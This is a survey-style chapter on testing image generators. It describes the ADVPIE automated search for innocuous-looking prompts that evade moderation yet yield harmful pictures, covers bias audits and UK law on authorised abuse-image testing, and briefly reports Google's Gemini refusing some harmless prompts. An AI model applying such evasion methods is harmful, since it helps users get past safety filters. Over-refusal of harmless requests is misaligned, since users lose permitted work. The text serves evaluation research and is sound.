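If a harmless-looking prompt scores −0.5 and its picture scores 0.5, the combined score is 0.5. If an openly harmful prompt and its picture both score 0.8, the combined score is 0.48, so the search ranks the harmless-looking prompt slightly higher.

Every token in the prompt (a word or part of a word) receives this combined score. ADVPIE averages each token's scores over the search and makes tokens with high averages more likely in later prompts, with a smaller boost for those it has already repeated. This gives the policy agent only rough information about individual words, because a word that has no effect gets the same score as a word in the same prompt that changed the picture. Only averaging over many prompts can separate them.

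#### Tests and success rates

GPT-4o wrote 30 harmless starting prompts for each of 11 categories of harm. Each search ran for 20 rounds with three pictures per round, which gives 600 prompts per category. An attempt succeeded if OpenAI's moderation tool allowed the prompt and an image judge flagged at least one of the three pictures. For a commercial Stable Diffusion service, the service's own moderation replaced OpenAI's tool.

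Gemma3-4B, LlavaGuard and Google's SafeSearch scored the results automatically. The last column below gives the success rate by majority vote of three human annotators, who judged individual prompt-picture pairs.

| Target | Gemma | LlavaGuard | SafeSearch | Human majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, safety-trained | 30.5% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, safety-trained | 32.5% | 23.6% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
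| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.8% | 45.4% | 1.7% | 12.0% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.7% | 49.6% | 1.2% | 11.0% |
| Commercial Stable Diffusion service | 50.5% | 38.0% | 1.2% | – |

Ma and colleagues compared ADVPIE with three other search methods, FLIRT, ART and Groot. ADVPIE had the highest rate for every combination of target and judge except the safety-trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 judged by Gemma, where FLIRT reached 33.3%. Its lead over FLIRT was sometimes small. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with LlavaGuard as the judge, ADVPIE's rate was 45.4% and FLIRT's was 43.4%.

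SafeSearch's rates are low partly because it focuses on adult content and violence. This study's 11 categories are much wider and include political content, public health and spam. The political category covers elections, voting and protests, so an ordinary picture of a polling station could count as harmful.

But these broad categories do not explain the high average. Without deception, politics, health and spam, ADVPIE's average on the commercial service under Gemma would rise from 50.5% to 51.8%. Hate had the highest rate, at 77%. That category covers hateful symbols, and its starting prompts included a museum exhibit of banned symbols, so the judge could flag an accurate image of a legitimate request.

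#### Removing parts of the system

The team removed parts of ADVPIE one at a time to see which mattered, and tested the remaining system on sexual content from the safety-trained Stable Diffusion 2.1. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows what share of the prompts that passed the text check produced a picture Gemma flagged.

| Version | Passed the text check | Succeeded | Succeeded after passing |
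|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 54.8% | 37.7% | 69% |
| Without written reasons | 47.2% | 30.5% | 65% |
| Without any structured feedback | 48.3% | 27.3% | 57% |
| Without token weighting | 45.2% | 24.5% | 54% |
| Without score-based guidance | 37.8% | 21.8% | 58% |

Removing the score-based guidance, which supplies examples of earlier successes, hurt performance the most, even more than removing all the structured feedback. This was largely because fewer prompts then passed the text check. Ma and colleagues suggest that without examples the agent drifts towards prompts that are either ineffective or too explicit.

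None of these versions removed the picture, so the experiment does not measure how much seeing it helps. The comparison with other systems is also inconclusive. ART uses the pictures too, but under Gemma and LlavaGuard it did worse than FLIRT on all four open generators. A text-only agent has less information, but the judge's scores and a few good examples can help it considerably.

### When most flagged pictures are harmless

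All these success rates depend on the image judge's accuracy. Suppose 2% of a generator's pictures are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of those (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the rest (its specificity). Among 1,000 pictures, 20 are harmful and the judge flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The reported rate is therefore 6.7%, but only 18 of the 67 flagged pictures (27%) are harmful.

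If the draws are independent and every prompt carries the same risk, counting a prompt as a failure when the judge flags any of its three pictures gives a failure rate of 18.8%, but only 5.9% of prompts would have produced a harmful picture.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that medical statisticians have long used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

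true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and notes that testers must estimate the error rates from examples with known labels.

Those estimates have to be precise when failures are rare. If the judge cleared 94% of harmless pictures instead of 95%, the same flagged rate would mean a true rate of 0.8%. At 93%, the formula would give a negative rate.

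An automated search also changes the mix of pictures that the judge has to score. If the judge mistakes red paint for blood, prompts with red paint score well and the search generates more of them. The judge's error rate on a random set of pictures may then be far lower than its error rate on the search's pictures. A tester therefore needs human labels for a sample of the pictures that the search produced, including some that the judge did not flag.

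Image judges also vary widely in quality. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three of them with human labels on 400 generated pictures. Stable Diffusion's safety checker matched the labels 59.0% of the time, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion 73.5%, and OpenAI's moderation tool 89.2%. *UnsafeBench* (2024) found that several classifiers, including NudeNet, which was trained on real photographs, did worse on AI-generated pictures than on real ones.

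### Whether the searches exploited their judges

FLIRT used Q16 and NudeNet both to guide the search and to measure its success, so a higher success rate could mean a better attack or just a better way of triggering the classifiers. It also counted a picture as harmful if either classifier gave it a score of at least 0.5, so a false positive from either one was enough. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) set NudeNet's threshold at 0.8 because the classifier produces many false positives at lower thresholds.

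Mehrabi and colleagues tested whether errors in the classifiers would change their findings. They flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the classifiers' labels at random, and the scoring rule still had the highest success rate. But they did not test classifiers that make the same mistake every time, which a search can learn to exploit. It cannot learn to exploit random errors, because the same picture may be flagged once and passed the next time. The team did not compare the labels with human judgements, partly to avoid exposing people to the pictures.

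*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) found that NudeNet missed at least three-quarters of the nudity that people confirmed on four commercial generators. It also found that one earlier search's success rate fell from 73% to 7% when a judge calibrated on human labels rescored its pictures.

In ADVPIE, Gemma also guides the search and scores the results, although Ma and colleagues describe guidance and assessment as separate. The scores from LlavaGuard and SafeSearch are less circular because neither tool guided the search. Human annotators provide stronger evidence. They judged whether the prompt looked harmless and whether the picture was harmful in 220 prompt-picture pairs for each combination of method and target, 3,520 in total.

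Human raters confirmed ADVPIE's advantage over the other methods. On FLUX, a majority judged 11.0% of its pairs successful, compared with 5.5% for ART and 5.0% for FLIRT. On the safety-trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, where Gemma had rated FLIRT slightly higher, human raters judged 11.5% of ADVPIE's pairs successful, compared with 6.0% of FLIRT's.

The human check gives much less support to the size of the success rates. Under Gemma, ADVPIE succeeded on 30% to 59% of prompts for the four open generators, but a majority of the human raters confirmed only 11% to 15% of pairs. Some of this gap arises because a prompt counts as a success if any of its three pictures is flagged. If exactly one picture was harmful for each successful prompt, the 58.7% rate per prompt on FLUX would mean 19.6% per picture, still well above the human figure of 11.0%. For the safety-trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same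 calculation gives 10.8%, below the human figure of 15.0%, so the counting rule could account for the whole gap there.

Errors in the text check may explain some of the rest. Several published prompts that passed moderation openly describe blood and injury, and a person would be unlikely to call them harmless.

The annotators often disagreed, even though they had discussed examples beforehand. At least one annotator counted 33.5% to 37.0% of ADVPIE's pairs as successes, but all three counted only 1.5% to 3.0% as successes. Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their prompts "reliably elicit harmful visual content" is too strong for these results.

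The human judgements also change the comparison between generators. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX appear nearly twice as vulnerable as the two safety-trained models when Gemma judges the images, but the human majority found little difference. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on success rates that are not comparable. The ART paper reported a success rate of at least 56% for its method, while Ma and colleagues measured 21% to 45% using Gemma. The two studies used different generators, text checks and image judges.

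## Demographic bias that shows only across many pictures

Automated searches judge one picture at a time. This works for nudity or blood, but demographic bias is harder to detect this way because there is nothing wrong with a single picture of a male engineer. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses labour statistics in which women make up 16% of engineers in the United States. A generator that matched the workforce would draw a man 84% of the time. It would draw ten men in a row about one time in six, and a hundred in a row about once in 37 million tries.

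This kind of bias is a failure of the whole set of pictures, not of any single picture. For a given prompt, let p be the share of pictures that show some attribute, such as a woman, and let q be the share that should. The generator fails when p and q differ by more than a tolerance the tester sets. This test is hard to apply because someone has to decide what each picture shows, p can only be estimated from a limited number of pictures, and people disagree about q.

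### Stable Bias: grouping pictures without labelling people

*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) audited Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2 on 146 professions. The researchers did not want to assign a gender or race to the person in each picture, since these people do not exist and have no true gender or ethnicity, and even a real person's identity cannot be determined from appearance.

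The team used two sets of prompts. The first asked for a "photo portrait" of someone at work and combined 17 options for ethnicity with four for gender: "man", "woman", "non-binary person" and the unspecified "person". These 68 prompts produced 2,040 pictures. The second set named only a profession. The prompt for a laboratory technician, for example, produced 210 pictures from each system.

A vision-language model converted each identity picture into a list of numbers representing the person's appearance, and a clustering program sorted the 2,040 pictures into 24 groups. The team then checked which words were common in each group's prompts. One group, for example, came mainly from prompts with "woman" or "non-binary" and "Black", "African American" or "multiracial". The team then assigned every profession picture to one of the groups. This let the team see which identity pictures a generated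 plumber resembles, without anyone having to assign the plumber a gender or race.

One group, whose prompts mostly asked for white men or left the gender open, received 40.1% of the profession pictures. Four groups in which "woman" was prominent received 25.5% in total. To compare these results with the US workforce, the team ranked the professions by their share of women workers and split them into five bands. The table's last three columns give the share of pictures in groups associated with the word "woman".

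| Professions | Women in US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second band | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle band | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth band | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to women's actual share of the workforce in professions dominated by either sex, but fell 15 points short in those where men and women hold nearly equal numbers of jobs. DALL-E 2 fell short in every band. It also produced few pictures resembling the "Black" identity pictures, whatever the profession. In the band where 22.1% of US workers are Black, 4.5% of DALL-E 2's pictures fell into groups associated with that word, compared with 16.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's.

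These comparisons are approximate because the share of pictures in a group is not the same as the share of women or Black people. One group counted towards "Black" also includes many pictures from prompts for Southeast Asian and Indigenous people, so the real gap may be larger.

A check using captions ranked the three systems in the same order. Among captions with a gendered word, the share that mentioned women was 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2. The captioning model used a gendered word nearly 98% of the time, while a second model, which answered a question about each person's appearance, did so 46% of the time. Both models have biases of their own, and the word "non-binary" never appeared in the captions.

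DALL-E 2's result is surprising because OpenAI had announced in July 2022 a technique for making the model's pictures more diverse. Luccioni and colleagues could access the model only through OpenAI's interface, so they could not tell whether the company was altering their prompts or changing the model from day to day.

### Audits of newer generators

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (January 2026), Balestri tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four prompts that mean almost the same thing. Each model made 400 photorealistic pictures per prompt, and the face-analysis program DeepFace labelled them. The table shows the share labelled as men.

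| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

The two models have strong gender imbalances in opposite directions, but pooling them gives 61.5% women, which looks like a mild imbalance. An audit of GPT Image 1.5 that used only "someone" would also have shown a bias towards women. DeepFace labelled about 96% of each model's pictures white, although a separate measurement showed that the people in Gemini's pictures had darker skin on average.

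All three systems in *Stable Bias* drew too few women, whereas Gemini draws almost only women on Balestri's prompts. Those prompts named no profession, so the difference between the two results is not a measured trend. Gupta and Brown give a fairer comparison over time, because they used the same prompts on four generations of Stable Diffusion. They made 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations and labelled them with DeepFace. The share of men was 77.0% for version 1.5, 77.3% for 2.1, 81.0% for SDXL and 70.1% for 3 Medium, which dates from 2024.

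The last version improved unevenly. In ten occupations that Gupta and Brown class as historically female, the share of men fell from 65.5% in SDXL to 45.2% in the last version. But 98% of the pilots it generated were men, compared with between 80% and 88% in the earlier versions. The share of people labelled white rose from 56.7% to 62.0% over the four generations.

Audits of the same model can also disagree. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight open generators and reported that all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 were fairly balanced by sex but much less so by race. Those seven included SDXL, which produced the highest share of male figures among the four generators in Gupta and Brown's test.

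In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) studied attractiveness, a trait that earlier audits had mostly ignored. They gave 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026 prompts that combined 14 racial, ethnic and national categories with two sexes and eight occupations but never mentioned looks. Three programs then scored the attractiveness of 51,300 generated faces and a large set of photographs.

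The two main programs scored faces from prompts for White people higher than faces from prompts for Black or Nigerian people, for every generator. Such programs learn from human ratings and could favour White faces, so the team also ran them on the photographs. The gap between White and Black people was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated faces on one program, and 0.38 and 0.74 on the other. A constant bias in the programs would not explain why the gap was so much wider in the generated faces.

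The programs were less reliable for judging whether newer models had improved. In their scores, the attractiveness advantage of Midjourney's faces over photographs shrank from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8, but human raters put the increase at 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale. The raters also found the faces from all 23 generators with enough rated pictures more attractive than the photographs, including three recent commercial models for which the programs' scores showed no such advantage.

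An excess of attractive faces may also affect how people judge real candidates. Alvero and colleagues ran a simulated hiring task with 570 people. After seeing candidates paired with attractive AI-generated faces, participants rated a later set of real candidates as less trustworthy and less hireable. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

### Finding biases that nobody listed

Alvero and colleagues had to think of attractiveness before they could measure it. *OpenBias* (2024) presents a way to search for biases without listing them in advance. A language model reads a set of captions and proposes attributes that might be skewed, along with their possible values. The generator makes pictures from the same captions. A vision model then answers a question about each picture, such as what colour the train is, and a program scores how unevenly the answers are spread.

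The score uses entropy, which is highest when every value is equally common. If an attribute has K possible values with shares p₁ to p_K, then

score = 1 − H / log K, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K).

A set of pictures scores 0 if every value appears equally often and 1 if all the pictures show the same value. With two values, a 70–30 split scores 0.12 and a 90–10 split scores 0.53. The score doesn't show which value is more common, so 70 men and 30 women score the same as 30 men and 70 women.

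Tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2 and XL found familiar skews, such as in the race of children, and others that demographic audits do not cover, such as in the brand of laptops and the colour of trains. Most people will not mind if a generator mostly produces red trains, but a laptop maker might object to a skew in brand. The method can find such patterns, but a person still has to decide which are harmful.

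It also has the limits of both models. It can't measure an attribute that the language model never proposes, and the vision model may share the generator's stereotypes. If the vision model labels anyone in an apron as a woman, the results will show a skew that isn't in the pictures.

Later papers give examples of what *OpenBias* misses, though each comes from a competing method. In one example from *MineTheGap* (2025), *OpenBias* proposed the animal and the basket material as possible biases for the caption "A hedgehog nestled in a handwoven rattan basket", then discarded both because the caption already specified them. Across 200 prompts that *MineTheGap* had picked out as biased, *OpenBias* identified only 19 different kinds of bias. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports 31.1% detection accuracy for *OpenBias* and 91.6% for its own system, on a benchmark that includes details such as spiky hair and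 sleeve tattoos, which *OpenBias* was never meant to detect.

### How many pictures an audit needs

Suppose that a generator draws 100 pictures of a judge and 30 show women. If the draws are independent, the usual 95% interval for the true share is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.30 ± 0.09,

or about 21% to 39%. An equal share of 50% lies well outside the interval. But 34% of US judges are women, and that figure lies inside it. The same 100 pictures show that the generator falls short of equal shares and leave open whether it differs from the actual judiciary.

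The confidence interval for the share of women narrows slowly, because halving it takes four times as many pictures. If 300 of 1,000 pictures showed women, it would run from 27% to 33%. If three of ten did, it would run from about 11% to 60%, using a formula better suited to small samples. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) used ten pictures per occupation for each model, which can reveal an extreme skew in one occupation but little else.

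Small samples from many occupations can reveal bias when combined. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney drew a woman for 11 of 67 occupations, or 16%. One picture of a male plumber is almost no evidence of how Midjourney draws plumbers in general, but the 16% share across all the occupations is hard to explain by chance when women hold 47% of US jobs. The comparison is rough because the 67 occupations may not mirror the workforce.

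Testing many occupations also produces false alarms. If a generator matched the workforce perfectly in all 146 professions in *Stable Bias*, about seven would still fall outside their 95% intervals by chance.

Real audits often don't use independent draws. Gupta and Brown made 100 pictures per occupation with each model and give a margin of error of about 9.8 points. But they used the same 20 random starting points with each of five wordings, so the 100 pictures may carry less information than 100 independent draws. They also report that wording affects newer models more. The standard deviation of the share of men across wordings was 9.6 points in the oldest model and 13.3 in the newest. But each wording had only 20 pictures. For an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, the share of men in independent samples of 20 would have a standard deviation of about 11 points even if the wording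 had no effect.

### Equal shares, labour statistics or the user's context

More pictures give a better estimate of what a generator draws, but researchers still have to choose a target to compare it with. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) reviews how they choose one. Some want equal shares for each group, others want shares that match real statistics, and others test whether the generator draws every group equally well. The review found that many papers measure the distance to a target without defining how close is close enough. It cites Naik and Nushi as an exception. They allowed a margin of five points either way and found that 8 of 43 occupations fell within it.

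The case for equal shares is that pictures influence what people think is normal. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common a group is. A generator that copied today's workforce would keep showing children that mechanics are men. Using equal shares as the target also requires no outside data, which suits an automatic method such as *OpenBias*.

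But the target depends on which groups the tester lists, and for many attributes nobody would want it. It also doesn't account for real differences between jobs. A generator that showed 87% of nurses as women, the actual share in the United States, would score 0.44 on the *OpenBias* scale, much worse than one with a 70–30 split.

Testers can use labour statistics to measure how far a generator's pictures differ from the real workforce. Women made up 22% of the social workers in Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures, compared with 82% of real ones. A developer can defend matching the statistics as a target without saying how society should look, but critics can object that this treats the results of past discrimination as correct. The figures are also American, cover only two genders and do not always match the prompt. "Cleaner" could mean a US job category that is 29% women or another that is 89%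 women, and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%.

A third option is to set the target according to how the pictures will be used. An illustrator for a Ghanaian textbook and an advertiser in Norway may both ask for a doctor but want different people. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes a system in which the user chooses equal shares, regional statistics or their own distribution as the target. A language model then splits the request into separate prompts, such as prompts for doctors with light, medium and dark skin. *FairGen* (2025), another method for steering a generator towards chosen shares, leaves the definition of fairness open because it may depend on the use.

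Letting users specify the demographic distribution respects what they want, but most people who type "a doctor" will not specify one. The developer still has to choose a default, which in *Who Defines Fairness?* is equal shares. A user can also choose a skewed target.

Context seems the best guide to what a particular user should get, but an auditor usually knows only the prompt. The practical course is to publish the measured shares and compare them with more than one target. Often the choice of target makes no difference. Women are 48% of US scientists, so equal shares and labour statistics give nearly the same target, and the four Stable Diffusion models in Gupta and Brown's test missed both, with women making up 1% to 18% of the scientists they generated. For mechanics, of whom 4% are women, the two targets lead to opposite verdicts.

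### Google's overcorrection in 2024

Developers who correct a skew can create new errors. In February 2024 Google let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people, then paused the feature about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) described historically inaccurate pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to draw white people. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

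Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

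An audit that used only open requests, such as football players or people walking dogs, could have given this version of Gemini an excellent score. To find the problem, it would have needed to include requests that specify a person, such as Raghavan's example of "a white veterinarian with a dog", and requests set in a particular time and place. It would also have had to count refusals by group, because a refused request adds no picture to the distribution.

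## Testing for pictures that are illegal to make

Testers check an image generator for nudity, violence or bias by making pictures and looking at them. Testing for child sexual abuse material this way can be a crime, because UK law prohibits making or possessing such pictures even when they are AI-generated.

Testers can make an illegal picture inadvertently, even when they are looking for something else. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove this material from the internet, pointed out that people testing a product's safeguards could break the law this way when it welcomed a change in the law in *AI imagery getting more 'extreme'* (2025).

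The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, wrote in a *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether their models could make illegal images, or faced "significant legal risk" if they did. They could not find out when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

### The United Kingdom's testing defence

The Crime and Policing Bill already included a power for ministers to authorise tests to investigate "child sexual abuse image-generators", meaning tools made or adapted to produce these pictures. On 12 November 2025 the government proposed replacing it with a broader power that also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The new power could also apply to text. *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, a letter from Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible for the bill in the House of Lords, cites advice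 on grooming techniques as an example.

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The table summarises the testing provisions, sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

| Question | Answer in the Act |
|---|---|
| Who may test? | Anyone the Secretary of State authorises; the Act names no organisation |
| For what purpose? | To investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or to test whether it could be used that way |
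| Which offences does the defence cover? | A list that includes offences on indecent images of children, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent |
| Under what conditions? | Regulations or the Secretary of State will set them |
| What if a tester breaks them? | Regulations may allow ministers to suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and may create offences punishable by a fine |
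| Who pays? | Regulations may charge fees to recover the government's costs |
| Is it in force? | The power to make regulations is, since 29 June 2026 |

The last row matters most to a tester because sections 111 and 112 do not protect anyone by themselves. Ministers must make regulations, Parliament must approve them, and the Secretary of State must then authorise the tester. Until then, the tester faces the same legal risk as before.

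The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source as reports more than double* (2025), named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely testers. According to the Home Office memorandum, ministers could also authorise civil servants. Parliament will not vote on individual authorisations. In a November debate, the government promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). It also planned to have experts help design measures to prevent leaks and support the researchers.

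Much of the same part of the Act was still not in force on 25 August 2026. This included section 72, which makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a child sexual abuse image-generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. Testing is still legally risky because older laws, including the Protection of Children Act 1978, already cover the pictures themselves.

Section 72 has a separate defence for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A company could argue that its testing prevents crime, but it would have to prove this after being charged. With authorisation under section 111, it would know its legal position before it began testing.

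In the United States, section 2252A of the federal criminal code has a much narrower defence, for someone who possesses fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This might help someone who finds one by accident, but it would not cover a red team that generates hundreds, and it does not apply to production. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, addresses the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but it does not set up a system like the UK's for authorising testers.

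### Whether testing should be compulsory

Under the UK Act, a company may apply to test its model but does not have to. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, objected that the measure was "permission, not obligation", according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). She proposed an amendment that would have required companies to assess the risk that their services could produce child sexual abuse images, and to reduce within 14 days any risk they found.

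Kidron's main concern was general-purpose generators. The new offence covers tools made or adapted for abuse, but general-purpose models could still produce the same pictures, according to the explanatory statement UK Parliament published with the amendment. The Internet Watch Foundation took a similar position in *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, calling for compulsory testing before AI systems go on the market.

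Hanson had opposed an earlier version of the proposal in November, arguing that it would place "unmanageable and unnecessary" burdens on the National Crime Agency and the media regulator Ofcom, and create legal uncertainty by duplicating the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful online content. In March he asked Kidron to withdraw her amendment in favour of a new government amendment that would bring more AI services under that law. He also argued that the testing defence would give companies the confidence to look for weaknesses. Kidron replied that officials had told her the government's amendment would cover only chatbots.

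The Lords rejected her amendment by 145 votes to 121 on 2 March 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

The duplication argument was weak when Hanson first made it. According to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026), Ofcom's position was that pictures a chatbot makes without searching the internet generally fell outside the Online Safety Act, except for pornography, which needed age checks, and pictures that users could share with one another on the service. A standalone generator could therefore escape most of the duties that Hanson said Kidron's amendment would duplicate.

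A harder objection to answer came from a speaker in the March debate who supported the aim but asked what standard would apply to companies' assessments of their own products, and what would happen if an assessment was superficial. A legal duty to assess risk does not guarantee a good test. The prompts, the number of pictures and the judge all affect the result, so a company could choose them to produce a low failure rate.

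The law cannot sensibly require a test that it also treats as a crime, so it has to permit testing first. But a voluntary system depends on companies wanting to know whether their models can make illegal images, and those with the weakest safeguards may be the least likely to apply for permission.

### Indirect tests

An authorised tester could estimate how often a generator produces illegal pictures. If 3,000 independent attempts with a given set of prompts produced none, the tester could be 95% confident that the rate for those prompts was below about 0.1%. Other testers have to use indirect evidence, which cannot give this rate.

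Stanford University researchers found child sexual abuse material in datasets used to train Stable Diffusion, according to a speaker in the November Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament. One way to find such material is hash-matching, which compares files with a database of known illegal pictures. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse* (2026) describes how online platforms use it.

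This method misses illegal pictures that are not yet in the database. In its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), the government acknowledges the same limit for border officers' scans of phones and laptops. Even a perfect check would not show what a generator can produce, because a model can combine things that never appeared together in its training pictures, and a model trained on some illegal pictures may rarely or never produce one. Outsiders also need access to the training data, which many companies do not publish.

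A tester can check separately whether a generator draws sexual images of adults and whether it draws ordinary pictures of children. If it can do both, it may be able to combine them. This is a reason for concern, but it does not show whether the safeguards would block the combination or how often they would fail. If the generator seems unable to draw sexual images at all, that is some reassurance, though the tester may have missed the ability.

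A developer can test the prompt filter alone by running it on forbidden requests without sending them to the generator. This test shows which requests the filter blocks, but not what the generator would draw from the ones it passes, so it would miss failures like those in Adversarial Nibbler.

The Internet Watch Foundation acted on 426 reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024. The number of pictures and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, which is possible because each report refers to a webpage that may contain one picture or many. In the first half of 2026, the foundation's analysts identified 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition of abuse material.

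These counts are good evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory. They cannot give a failure rate for any generator, because nobody knows how many attempts it took to produce the pictures. They also depend on how hard people look and how well they can recognise AI-generated images.

Some of the pictures may also come from altered models. According to the government's factsheet, offenders train ordinary models further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. A test of the original model, even a direct and authorised one, would not show what an altered copy can do. This matters most for models whose parameters anyone can download.

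### Grok and consent

In the winter of 2025 to 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Hanson told the Lords in March that people had used it to create and share "vile, degrading and non-consensual intimate deepfakes". Another speaker said some of the material involved children.

Mondaq reports that Ofcom, the European Commission and the UK's data protection regulator opened investigations into AI tools used for this kind of abuse, although it does not name Grok. Ofcom could act against the platform it was investigating because the chatbot was built into that platform. A standalone chatbot might have been beyond Ofcom's powers.

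Pictures of adults give the tester a different problem, because the image alone may not show whether the person consented. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence in the UK to create an intimate image of an adult, or ask for one, without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. If a woman asks an image editor to make an intimate picture from her own photograph, and a stranger makes the same request with the same photograph, the results could be identical, but only the woman's is made with her consent.

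A judge who sees the photograph, the request and the result still can't tell whether the person in the photograph agreed to the edit, which is what separates the two cases. Adding more judges would not help. A more varied panel may notice more harms, as with the Adversarial Nibbler pictures, but raters of any background would still be unable to tell whether the person agreed.

The developer therefore has to deal with consent before the model makes the picture. It could refuse every request for an intimate image of a real person, but that would also block images of people who have consented. It could instead ask for evidence of consent, but testers would then need to check how well that process works in addition to what the model draws.

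Section 99 of the Act, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence under UK law to make or supply a tool for generating intimate images of people. A developer has a defence if it can prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the subject's consent. A low failure rate might support that defence, but the developer would also have to show what steps it took.

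The testing defence covers the offences of creating and requesting intimate images without consent, but not this new offence of making or supplying the tool. Someone who builds or adapts such a tool to study it may therefore need to rely on another defence, such as the one for preventing or investigating crime. Ministers can change the list of covered offences by regulation.

The European Union has also passed a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU AI law. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, but the ban applies only from 2 December (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

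Testers can run a direct test without victimising anyone by using photographs of adults who have agreed to take part and to the kinds of picture the test may produce. The tester gives the system no evidence of their consent. If the system makes an intimate picture anyway, it would probably do the same with a stranger's photograph, because it had no information to distinguish the two. The volunteers' consent would need to cover who sees the pictures and when the tester deletes them. This approach cannot work for children, because their agreement would not make the pictures lawful.

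## Red teaming the Segment Anything Model

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), released by Meta in 2023, is a perception model. A user clicks on an object in an image or draws a box around it, and SAM returns a mask that outlines the object. SAM doesn't produce text or refuse requests, so a tester looks for masks that are wrong or reveal something private.

SAM's image encoder turns the picture into numbers, its prompt encoder does the same for the point or box, and its decoder combines the two into a mask. Meta trained it on over a billion masks from 11 million images, according to *Large Generative Model Assisted 3D Semantic Communication* (2024). Meta experimented with text prompts but left them out of the public code.

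In *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model*, Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues (2024) tested SAM on street scenes in bad weather, celebrities' faces and adversarial examples, which are images that someone has deliberately changed to cause an error. Only the adversarial examples require an attacker, since bad weather occurs naturally and the face test is about misuse by an ordinary user.

### Street photographs in artificial bad weather

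The weather test used dashboard photographs of streets in different cities, from the Cityscapes collection. Another team had used older kinds of image generator to make the photographs look as if they were taken at night, in snow or on wet roads, and to add raindrops on the windscreen.

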